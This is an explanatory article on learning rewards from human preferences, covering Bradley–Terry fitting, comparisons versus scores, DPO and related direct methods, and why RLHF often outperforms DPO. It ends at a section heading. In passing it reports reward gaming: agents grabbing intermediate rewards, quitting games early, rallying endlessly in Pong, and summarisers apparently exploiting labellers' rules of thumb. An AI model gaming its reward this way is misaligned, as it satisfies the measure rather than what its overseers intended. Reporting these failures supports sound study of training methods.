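# Design choices in learning a reward from human preferences: whether to infer a reward, what to compare, when to ask and how to normalise

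## How is a reward learned from human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine on tasks that people can judge but cannot easily define with a formula. A person looks at two examples of the machine's behaviour and picks the better one. A program fits a numerical score to many such answers, and the machine then practises until its behaviour scores well. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games, but its best-known use now is in training language models. The designer of such a system has to decide whether to fit a score at all, which behaviours to pair, how often to ask for comparisons, and how to rescale the score before training on it.

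Learning a reward from human comparisons builds on ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and picks an action using a rule called its policy, which is usually a neural network. Each action earns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that observes the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, but over many attempts it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. A trajectory is the full record of what an agent observed and did in one attempt, and a segment is a short stretch of that record.

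The thermostat's reward takes one line to write. Nobody knows how to write the equivalent for a household robot, and a slightly wrong reward can do real damage, because training optimises the reward as written even where it differs from what the designer meant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to escape negative rewards. Demonstrations help only with tasks a person can perform, which excludes controlling a many-jointed robot with a body quite unlike ours. Nor can a person reward the agent live, since these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, people judge a small sample of behaviour, and designers train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgement of the rest.

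### The loop

Kaufmann and colleagues recount that two groups independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. Most later work builds on the version that Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind presented in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their method ran three processes in parallel.

- **Acting.** The policy moves about in its environment and produces trajectories. The reward model scores every step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise the total predicted reward. The agent never sees the true reward, if one exists.
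- **Labelling.** A program cuts pairs of segments from those trajectories and shows each pair to a person, the labeller, as two short clips. One such pair is a query. The labeller picks a clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair. The recorded answer is a label.
- **Refitting.** Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the labels, and the new version goes back to scoring the policy's behaviour.

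These processes run asynchronously, so the policy keeps training even when no labeller is working. Labellers were told to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what the clip showed. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were to judge movement to the right first and use height to break ties. For the Atari games, they first had to play the game for five minutes.

### From choices to numbers

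A label records a choice, so fitting a reward to it takes some assumption about how rewards produce choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Add up the predicted rewards over all the steps of a segment and call the total R. The chance that a labeller prefers segment A to segment B is then

P = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

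The chance that A is preferred depends only on the difference between the totals. It is one half when the totals are equal and approaches 1 as A's total grows relative to the other. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

The reward model should make the labels already collected as probable as possible. For a single pair, the quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss,

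loss = −[m ln P + (1 − m) ln(1 − P)]

where m is 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 if the labeller chose B, and ½ for a tie. Training minimises the sum of this loss over the labelled pairs.

Suppose the reward model gives A a total of 2.0 and B a total of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so P is 0.73. If the labeller picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller picks B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The slope of the loss determines how much a label changes the two totals. Its size is 0.27 if the labeller picks A and 0.73 if the labeller picks B, so an unexpected answer changes the reward model nearly three times as much as an expected one.

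People also misclick, even when the right answer is obvious. Under the bare formula, one wrong click on a pair whose totals lie ten points apart produces a loss of about 10, enough to shift the reward model towards the mistake. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the predicted chance in the example from 0.73 to 0.71 (0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5). It also caps predictions at 0.95, which limits the loss from any single label to about 3.0.

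This model is a convenient approximation, and using it doesn't require believing that human values really are single numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons held back from training and by the behaviour it leads to, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute measure. The assumption that people judge segments by summing rewards is also open to doubt. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared it with the assumption that people prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to the best available. When both models were fitted to the same human answers, the regret model tended to produce better-performing policies. Its advantage was statistically significant when the experimenters split the data into 5 to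 50 parts, and just missed significance at 100.

### What the 2017 experiments found

The first tests used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a known reward function, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent and used to measure how well it did. Clips lasted one to two seconds and labellers took three to five seconds on average to answer, so each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Labellers judged less than 1% of what the agent did. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on answers from a simulated labeller, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward.

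On the robot tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward, although the runs were less stable. Training with 1,400 simulated labels worked slightly better than training on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. They were clearly better on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions told labellers to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

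The Atari games were harder. On most of them, agents trained on 5,500 human labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated labels, or slightly worse. Agents trained on simulated labels matched or nearly matched true-reward training on BeamRider and Pong, but never on Breakout or SpaceInvaders. With human labels, the agent failed to clear the first level of Qbert, where short clips can be confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it beat the standard algorithm because labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. I would not rely on any one of these differences, because each human-label result is a single run, and one of the experimenters labelled two of the robot tasks.

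The method also worked where no reward function existed. Hopper learned to do backflips from about 900 answers, given in less than an hour. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's announcement of the work, describes this as 900 bits of feedback. Labour already cost at least as much as computing. A day's training on Atari cost about $25, and 5,000 labels would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

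### Why people compare and do not score

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people gave comparisons far more consistently, although scores seem to hold more information. To remove the effect of human inconsistency, they also tried replacing the labels with each clip's exact true total reward and fitting the reward model to those totals by least squares. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely that the totals were hard to fit. On Atari, where the experimenters had clipped the rewards and so removed that difficulty, neither approach was consistently better. Part of the advantage of comparisons therefore comes from how the reward model is fitted, and would remain even if people could score perfectly.

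The broadest evidence on the human part comes from an older paper, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), which reports seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers gave numbers and others compared pairs. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors in both. For taglines and search results, which have no correct answer, they counted disagreement between workers as error.

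| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
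| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing items was faster and more accurate than scoring them throughout, though on some tasks it was only slightly more accurate. But a choice between two items gives at most one bit of information, while a mark out of 100 can give several. Shah and colleagues showed mathematically that the error of the final estimates shrinks at the same rate with either kind of answer, so which works better depends on how much less noisy the comparisons are. They advised trying both on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

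*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a more recent study of aesthetic judgements, supports this caution. Annotators agreed more closely when they compared pairs than when they scored items singly. In single scoring, one annotator gave the extreme marks 10% of the time and another 81%. But Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, found no such advantage for machine translations. Raters agreed about as much on five-point marks as on pairwise choices (0.23 and 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and agreement on the marks rose to 0.28 once the researchers had corrected for each rater's personal habits. A reward model trained on the marks also tracked translation quality better and led to slightly better translations. The study is small, with only 800 translations, but it shows that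 a simple statistical correction can remove much of what is wrong with scores.

Judging responses singly and judging them in pairs may not measure the same thing. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected judgments of the same responses shown both ways, and the resulting preferences were inconsistent on 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper's explanation is that annotators focus on different qualities in the two settings.

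A deeper objection is that comparisons do not record how much better the winner is. The Bradley–Terry model estimates this from how often people agree, so a 73% majority implies a reward gap of 1 and a 95% majority a gap of about 3. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula treats the two improvements as equal. They prove that no algorithm can always find the best language model from comparisons alone. Suppose each of two language models is better on one of two prompts, and two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better but disagree on which prompt matters more. The developers supply identical labels but want different models, so any algorithm must fail one of them.

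To fix this, they asked five labellers how much they would pay for each improvement, across 25,000 pairs, which took roughly 6–10% longer per pair. In a small test where labellers could state which of two whole models they preferred, training on the amounts identified the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. In a full training run on the real labels, the two methods favoured the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%), but training on the amounts did better when the researchers weighted the pairs by those amounts (56.7% against 52.8%). The proof is sound, but the practical gain so far is modest, and the payments were hypothetical. Labellers now often mark the strength of a preference on a five- or eight-point scale, Lambert reports, but at least some developers then reduce it to a plain choice for training.

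### The same loop with text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language models. Five thousand comparisons were enough to steer the style of a text, for instance towards positive sentiment. Summarising took 60,000, and the resulting models copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers liked the summaries, but the researchers suspected that the models were exploiting the labellers' rules of thumb.

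A prompt with two responses replaces the two clips. The policy is the language model itself, which picks one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and a trajectory is a prompt together with the whole response. The reward model is usually another language model with a small added layer that outputs one number, r, for the complete response. There are no steps to sum over, and the formula becomes

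P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(prompt, response 1) − r(prompt, response 2))))

so scores of 2.0 and 1.0 again give 0.73, with the same losses as before.

The robots also began with random movements, whereas a language model can already write, and careless training can spoil that ability. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the starting model (the reference policy), and a coefficient β sets its weight. The scale has changed too. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model, according to Lambert, who puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000. RLHF is now one of several training stages. It usually follows training on example answers, and is often combined with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check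 the result.

### Where the design choices arise

A developer can skip fitting a reward model and train the policy directly on the labels, as direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. Developers must also choose what behaviour to show the labeller. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues found single frames far less useful than clips on the robot tasks, and their rule for picking informative pairs did worse than random choice on some tasks. When to ask for labels depends on how fast the policy changes. With labels from only the start of training, one Pong agent learned to keep a rally going for ever without trying to score. Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so Christiano and colleagues normalised the reward to have an average of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on it.

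## Why learn a reward, when a policy can be trained on comparisons directly?

The original reason for fitting a reward model was to save human labour. In the 2017 Atari experiments, each agent played for 50 million timesteps, or more than 900 hours at 15 timesteps a second. Labellers would have had to make a million comparisons to judge all of that play in clips of the length they were shown. They made 5,500, and a reward model fitted to those could score every other step with almost no extra labour.

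At the 2017 price of $36 for 5,000 labels, a million comparisons would have cost about $7,200. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they had reduced the human judgement needed by a factor of roughly 1,000, although the factor is nearer 200 on these Atari figures. They saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels much further, since the labels for an Atari run already cost little more than the $25 of computing.

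This argument depends on the policy needing far more practice than anyone can judge. A robot that starts from nothing does need that much, but a language model can already write and might learn enough from the labelled responses alone. RLHF would then add the work of training a separate reward model and generating text from the policy throughout training. The reward model can also introduce errors. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, point out that it can overfit its labels and fail on behaviour unlike the labelled examples, and that developers have no true reward to check it against.

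### Direct preference optimisation

DPO is the best-known way to skip the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the same goal as RLHF, a high reward minus the KL penalty. For a prompt x, the policy π should maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y, and both averages run over the responses that π generates. The second average is the KL divergence.

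For any reward function, the policy that maximises this quantity has a known form:

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

π_best multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. No policy does better, because when both averages are put under one logarithm, the objective equals β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_best. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when π equals π_best.

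Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards of 2.0 and 1.0. The reference policy picks them 20% and 80% of the time, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β gives 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and 0.8 × e = 2.17. Their sum, Z, is 3.65, so the best policy picks the responses about 40% and 60% of the time. If β were 0.5, it would pick the better response about 65% of the time.

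For a real language model nobody can calculate Z(x), because there are far too many possible responses. DPO avoids the need to. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln(π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

In the example, the log ratios are 0.70 and −0.30 and ln Z is 1.30, which gives back the rewards of 2.0 and 1.0. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β ln Z(x), and it cancels:

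P = σ(β ln(π_best(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β ln(π_best(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). In the example, σ(0.70 + 0.30) = 0.73, the same probability a reward model would predict from scores of 2.0 and 1.0.

Everything left in the formula is a probability that a language model can compute. DPO replaces π_best with the policy being trained and minimises −ln P over the labelled pairs, with the preferred response as y₁. Rafailov and colleagues call the term β ln(π/π_ref) the implicit reward. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero, every P is 0.5 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Each update then makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other one. The update is larger when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly, and without this weighting the language model could degenerate.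 *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO has no separate KL penalty because the reference policy in the loss already serves the same purpose.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the implicit rewards from this change of variables can express any preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model. The change turns RLHF into ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of labelled pairs. Lambert attributes DPO's influence mainly to this simplicity, since DPO uses less computing and is easier to write from scratch. An earlier direct method, SLiC-HF, was never widely adopted.

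### From text to robots

DPO's cancellation works because both responses start from the same prompt. Two clips of a robot usually start from different states, and that is only part of the difficulty. *From r to Q* (2024) rederives DPO one token at a time, with each token as an action, and similar algebra applies to any task with many steps. Let V(s) be the best result, reward minus KL penalty, that a policy can expect from state s onwards. The rewards in a clip then add up to

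V(start) − V(end) + the sum of β ln(π_best/π_ref) over the steps + luck

where luck is how much better or worse the following states turned out than expected. Two complete responses to one prompt have the same V(start), and nothing follows their ends. Adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, so luck is zero as well. Only the log ratios remain, as in DPO. For a robot on a slippery floor, whose clips start and stop anywhere, the other terms stay in the formula. Zhang and Ying therefore consider DPO sound only for deterministic environments, where each action has a single possible outcome.

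An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, left rewards out of the derivation altogether. They assumed that a good policy acts more like the preferred clip than like the rejected one. At each recorded step, their method measures the distance between the clip's action and the action the policy would take in the same state. The average over the clip is the policy's distance from it, d. Training then maximises

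ln [exp(−d_preferred) / (exp(−d_preferred) + exp(−λ × d_rejected))]

The factor λ, between 0 and 1, keeps the policy near the recorded behaviour. If λ were 1, a policy at distances of 0.2 and 0.6 would score the same as one at 1.2 and 1.6, because only the gap between the distances would count. If λ is 0.5, the fraction in square brackets is 0.52 for the closer policy and 0.40 for the more distant one. The clips can start anywhere and the environment can be random, but the score does not distinguish a good action from one that happened to turn out well.

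An and colleagues had human labels for only 100 to 500 pairs of clips per task, along with a much larger body of unlabelled behaviour. They therefore trained a second network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, and used its predictions to label the rest. These predictions could change sharply between two almost identical clips, so they added a penalty that pushed the prediction towards 50% whenever the two clips being compared largely overlapped. Their method never assigns a reward to a single step, but it still relies on a learned predictor of human preferences.

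*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) assumes that labellers judge clips by regret rather than total reward. A clip's score is then the sum of the advantages of its actions, where an advantage measures how an action compares with what the best policy would do in the same state. Suppose a robot walks towards its goal in one clip and away from it in another, but reaches it in neither. If only reaching the goal earns a reward, the two clips have equal total rewards but different total advantages. The advantage takes the value of each state into account, so clips that start in different states are comparable.

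Hejna and colleagues then used a known result about policies that earn a small bonus for acting unpredictably. If α is the weight of that bonus, the best policy satisfies

advantage of action a in state s = α ln π_best(a|s)

A clip's score is therefore the sum of α ln π(a|s) over its steps, with later steps counting for less, and training fits these scores to the labels with the usual logistic formula. For example, with α = 1 and no discount, suppose the policy gives the two actions in one clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two in another clip 0.5 and 0.1. The products are 0.20 and 0.05, so the predicted chance of preferring the first clip is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%.

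This method works with random environments and with recordings of any policy. DPO is the special case in which both clips are one step long and start from the same state. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a variant with a KL penalty. With unlimited labels, the method finds the best policy, provided people judge by regret. With limited labels, many policies fit the labels equally well, including some that favour actions nobody recorded, so Hejna and colleagues borrowed the factor λ from An and colleagues.

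Training one network instead of four cut the time for a run on camera images from 16.5 hours to 10.2, but the savings in labour were less clear. In the main experiments, on six simulated manipulation tasks, the most densely labelled datasets compared every pair among 2,500 clips, or about 3.1 million simulated labels, and other datasets had 10,000 labels. When Hejna and colleagues had only 100 or 500 human labels, they also trained a network to predict people's choices and used it to label the rest of the data.

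### Comparing slightly different policies

Zhang and Ying's method uses comparisons only to find which way to adjust the current policy, without any formula that links preferences to the best policy. Each update has five steps.

1. Make a small random change to the policy's parameters, which gives a second, slightly different policy.
2. Run both policies N times and pair up the trajectories.
3. Ask M people about every pair, and record the share p who prefer the changed policy's trajectory.
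4. Turn each share into an estimated reward gap, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula in reverse, and average the gaps over the N pairs.
5. Move the parameters in the direction of the random change if the average gap is positive and the opposite way if it is negative, by an amount proportional to the gap.

If 600 out of 1,000 people prefer the changed policy's trajectory, the estimated gap is 0.41. Mathematicians call such methods zeroth-order because they use only measurements of how good each policy is, without a formula for the slope. The method allows random environments, trajectories that start from different states, and any known formula for how reward gaps produce choices in place of Bradley–Terry.

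This freedom requires a very large number of answers. In the main experiment, a simulated agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, and each update used 1,000 pairs with 1,000 answers each. That is a million answers per update, as many as it would have taken to judge an entire Atari run. Cutting the answers per pair to 100 had little effect on the final policy but made training less steady. Zhang and Ying also proved an upper limit on the number of answers needed. The limit grows with the eighth power of the number of policy parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies it by 256. The proof guarantees only that training reaches a policy that small changes can't improve, and a much better policy may exist.

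The grid experiment also tested how well DPO works in a random environment, where 40% of moves went in the opposite direction to the agent's choice. The zeroth-order method finished with an average return of 1.94, slightly ahead of a reward-model baseline, while DPO finished at −4.13. But online DPO, which applies the same loss to freshly labelled pairs from the current policy, reached 1.71. Both versions make the same faulty assumption, so randomness alone can't explain ordinary DPO's poor result. Zhang and Ying also attribute it to the weak reference policy that DPO had to stay close to.

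### SP3O

In *SP3O* (Segment Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization), Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) replaced the random changes with an ordinary gradient and the whole trajectories with short clips. SP3O saves a snapshot of the policy, runs it, cuts the trajectories into clips and pairs the clips at random. The clips in a pair need not start from the same state, and the environment can be random.

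Several evaluators judge each pair of clips. If a share p of them prefer the first clip, the estimated difference in return is D = ln(p / (1 − p)). With 50 evaluators, a 30–20 split gives a D of 0.41 and a 40–10 split gives 1.39. The return is meant to include both the rewards in the clip and those the evaluator expects afterwards if the policy stays the same. Evaluators must therefore predict how the policy they are watching will behave, whereas contrastive preference learning assumes they know how the best policy would act.

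The snapshot produced the clips, but the policy changes during training. SP3O corrects for this with weights. For the first clip, w₁ multiplies together, over all the steps, the ratio of the new policy's probability of the recorded action to the snapshot's. For the second clip, w₂ does the same with the policy from the previous update. The loss is

loss = −average of min(D × w₁ × w₂, D × clipped w₁ × clipped w₂)

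where the clipped weights keep each step's ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. If D is positive, making the first clip's actions more likely lowers the loss. Once the probability of an action is 20% above the snapshot's, raising it further generally brings no benefit, which keeps the policy from changing too much on the strength of one batch of labels. SP3O also uses every pair a second time with the clips swapped and the sign of D reversed, which takes no extra answers. After several passes over the batch, it saves a new snapshot and needs new labels.

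Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three simulated robots, with 100 runs per setting. They compared it with online DPO, the zeroth-order method and P3O. SP3O extends P3O, which *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) used to train language models on pairs of responses. On the longest tasks, SP3O beat all three methods on every robot with at least one of the clip lengths tried. On Swimmer, a snake-like robot, SP3O's results improved as the task grew longer, while the other methods' results got worse.

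Two details of the design favoured SP3O. It had three clip lengths available, and the best length depends on the labelling budget. Assmus and colleagues matched the total number of timesteps that each method's evaluators watched, but SP3O's simulated evaluators also based their answers on the rewards that came after each clip, which a person could only guess.

They also trained a language model with six billion parameters to write less toxic text, using single sentences as clips and an automatic toxicity detector as the judge. SP3O balanced low toxicity against staying close to the original model better than online DPO did, and about as well as P3O. With longer texts, it reduced toxicity faster than either. This experiment used one verdict per pair and set D to +1 or −1, so it did not test the estimate of return differences.

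None of these comparisons included a method that trains a reward model. The results support SP3O over other direct methods on long tasks, but they give no evidence that skipping the reward model is worthwhile.

The number of labels required suggests that training a policy directly on comparisons is often not worthwhile. SP3O needs several answers for each pair because a single answer makes the estimated preference probability p either 0 or 1, and the formula for D then gives an infinite value. Even with 50 answers, an estimated D of 0.41 has a standard error of about 0.29. A reward model can learn from one answer per pair because it fits a single function to all the pairs, so errors on similar pairs tend to average out.

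In the robot experiments, a task of 1,000 steps with 50-step clips would need about 900 pairs per batch to match the viewing time of the other methods. With 50 answers per pair and 100 batches, that is 4.5 million answers, which would cost about $32,000 at the 2017 rate. Christiano and colleagues came close to the results of training on the true reward with 700 labels, on earlier versions of the same robots. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but the first would need several thousand times as many answers.

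### Doing without a reusable scorer

A reward model is still useful after the policy is trained. A developer can use it to rank responses, score another model's behaviour or train a second policy without collecting more labels. The direct methods differ in how many of these uses they allow.

| Method | Same starting state needed? | Random environment allowed? | Answers per pair | What can judge new behaviour afterwards |
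| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Yes | No | One | The implicit reward, from the trained policy and its reference |
| An and colleagues | No | Yes | One | The network that predicts people's choices |
| Contrastive preference learning | No | Yes | One | The policy's own action probabilities |
| Zeroth-order training | No | Yes | 100 to 1,000 in tests | Nothing |
| SP3O | No | Yes | 50 in robot tests | Nothing |

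DPO's implicit reward can score any response, but computing it requires running both the trained model and the reference model. In contrastive preference learning, the policy's probabilities show how closely an action matches what the policy has learned, so they are a poor independent check on that policy. In zeroth-order training and SP3O, each label describes a gap between particular pieces of behaviour and is no longer useful once the policy has changed. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O suits only tasks where feedback is easy to get throughout training. They suggest replacing people with an AI judge or a set of rules, or training a network to predict preferences, though they note that such a network could have the same problems as a reward model.

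## When does a separate reward model lead to a better policy?

In most published comparisons, RLHF produces a better policy than DPO from the same labels. It does so even though a reward model fitted to those labels cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the labels do, and may contain less. New responses from the policy add no information about preferences either, if the same reward model labels them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods perform equally well under certain assumptions, and uses experiments to investigate why they don't in practice.

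### Why the two methods should tie

The proof assumes that the rewards the reward model can represent are exactly the implicit rewards the policy can represent, that training finds the exact best fit, and that the policy network can represent the best-fitting policy. Under these assumptions, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy, regardless of how many labels there are or which responses they cover.

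Both methods minimise the same loss on the same labels, so if they search the same set of functions, they find the same one, and the reward model's scores equal DPO's implicit rewards. RLHF then searches for the policy that maximises those scores minus the KL penalty, which is the policy the implicit rewards came from. In the earlier two-response example, using DPO's implicit rewards as the scores gives 0.2 × e^0.70 = 0.40 and 0.8 × e^−0.30 = 0.59, so reinforcement learning leads back to DPO's 40% and 60%.

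The assumption of identical sets is fairly realistic, because developers usually build the reward model and the policy from the same network.

### The gap on summaries

Swamy and colleagues tested whether using a separate reward model leads to a better policy when almost everything else is kept the same. They used about 93,000 labelled pairs of forum-post summaries and open language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The experiment had four steps.

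1. Fine-tune a model on example summaries, which gives the starting policy.
2. Train one copy with ordinary (offline) DPO on the human labels, and turn another copy into a reward model using the same labels.
3. Sample 25 summaries per post from a policy, rank them with the reward model, and keep the best and the worst as a new pair.
4. Train that policy on the new pairs with DPO, using the same settings as before.

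Steps 3 and 4 are a form of online DPO without new human labels. Because both methods use the same optimiser, they differ only in their training pairs.

Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO produced better summaries than offline DPO from the same starting policy and with the same number of training steps. With GPT-4o judging summaries of 600 posts, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers used smaller fractions of the labels. Online DPO also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the human labels did. A poorly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain these results, because the researchers had tuned offline DPO until it scored well above earlier published results. The further gain on top of offline DPO also appeared when they measured the training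 objective itself, so it can't be explained by GPT-4o's preferences alone.

### Explanations that fall short

Much of the benefit of online training seems to come from the separate reward model. Another popular explanation is that a policy learns more from its own responses than from someone else's, but Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on those responses come from a reward model trained on the old data, so it is unclear what the new responses could teach. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) offers more direct evidence. Zhang, Zhou and Cai found the same gap on dialogues, using two Pythia models and three rounds of online training. They then trained a policy on only the original pairs, but mixed the yes-or-no labels with probabilities predicted by a separate preference model. For example, a label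 of 1 might become 0.8 if the preference model rated the two responses as close. This matched the online method's performance and cut training time by about 42%. However, the preference model may be built from a different language model than the policy, which could bring in extra knowledge.

Another explanation is that DPO's loss can fail to penalise a policy for moving probability to responses that nobody labelled. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that DPO allows every solution that RLHF allows, and others. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and an annotator has compared only the first two, preferring the first. With β = 1, DPO's loss is the same for a policy that gives them 83.3%, 6.7% and 10% as for one that gives them 5%, 0.4% and 94.6%, because the first response is 12.5 times as likely as the second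 in both. RLHF's penalty distinguishes the two policies, because the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.31 for the first and 1.99 for the second. But the penalty helps only if the reward model gives the unlabelled response a sensible score, which the label doesn't ensure.

Swamy and colleagues accept that this difference contributes to the gap but doubt that it is the whole explanation. In earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap, and their own experiments used the same form of regularisation for both methods.

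Another possible explanation is that online training is an easier optimisation problem. Extra examples can make a solution easier to find even when they add no information, as extra filled-in squares do in a Sudoku puzzle. In a test of this, nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training barely changed the win rate.

Reward models may make better use of varied data. The human labels covered summaries from many policies, so Swamy and colleagues tested this idea on a narrower dataset, in which GPT-4o labelled summaries from the starting policy alone. Online DPO still improved the policy already trained with offline DPO, but when it began from the starting policy, it only matched offline DPO. They had expected this tie because the reward model was only relabelling the same kind of summaries. Even so, it suggests that the source of the pairs accounts for some of the original gap.

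The last of these explanations is that reward models score unfamiliar responses more accurately than policies do. Swamy and colleagues tested this by comparing an ordinary reward model with DPO's implicit reward and with a version of the implicit reward that had no reference policy. The ordinary model predicted held-out labels best and DPO's implicit reward predicted them worst. The ranking was the same when each model picked the best of many new summaries. But the models had started from the same network and trained on the same labels, and the ordinary one was already ahead on familiar data, which better handling of unfamiliar responses can't explain.

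### A reward may be simpler than a policy

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that recognising a good summary is easier to learn than writing one. Suppose a faithful summary gets a reward of 2 and any other gets 0, with β = 1. After one opening word, the reference policy goes on to write a faithful summary half the time, and after another it does so a tenth of the time. A reward model only has to tell faithful summaries from the rest. The best policy must also reflect the value of each opening word, which is ln(0.5 × e² + 0.5) = 1.43 for the first and ln(0.1 × e² + 0.9) = 0.49 for the second. Every possible word at every point in the text has such a value, which depends on what the reference policy tends to write next.

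DPO has to learn these values from the labels, whereas RLHF learns only the simpler reward from the labels and then works out the values through reinforcement learning, using as much compute as the developer has. In effect, RLHF searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. This argument relies on neural networks needing fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when the networks are large enough to express both. Many experiments support this, but researchers disagree about the cause.

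Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary from a batch almost as well as one the same size as the policy. A much larger reward model brought no clear benefit.

They also tested the explanation by removing the difference in difficulty, which should make the gap disappear. In one test, the policy wrote two-word summaries, so there was almost nothing to plan. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point. In the other, they replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. A reward model can predict this score perfectly only if it has effectively memorised the human summaries, and a policy that had memorised them could write them out. Online DPO brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO still helped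 slightly.

These are the strongest results in the paper because the explanation predicted them in advance. But both tests also changed other things. The two-word summaries were very short and labelled by GPT-4o, and ROUGE-L rewards exact wording in a way that human readers do not.

### Verifying without generating

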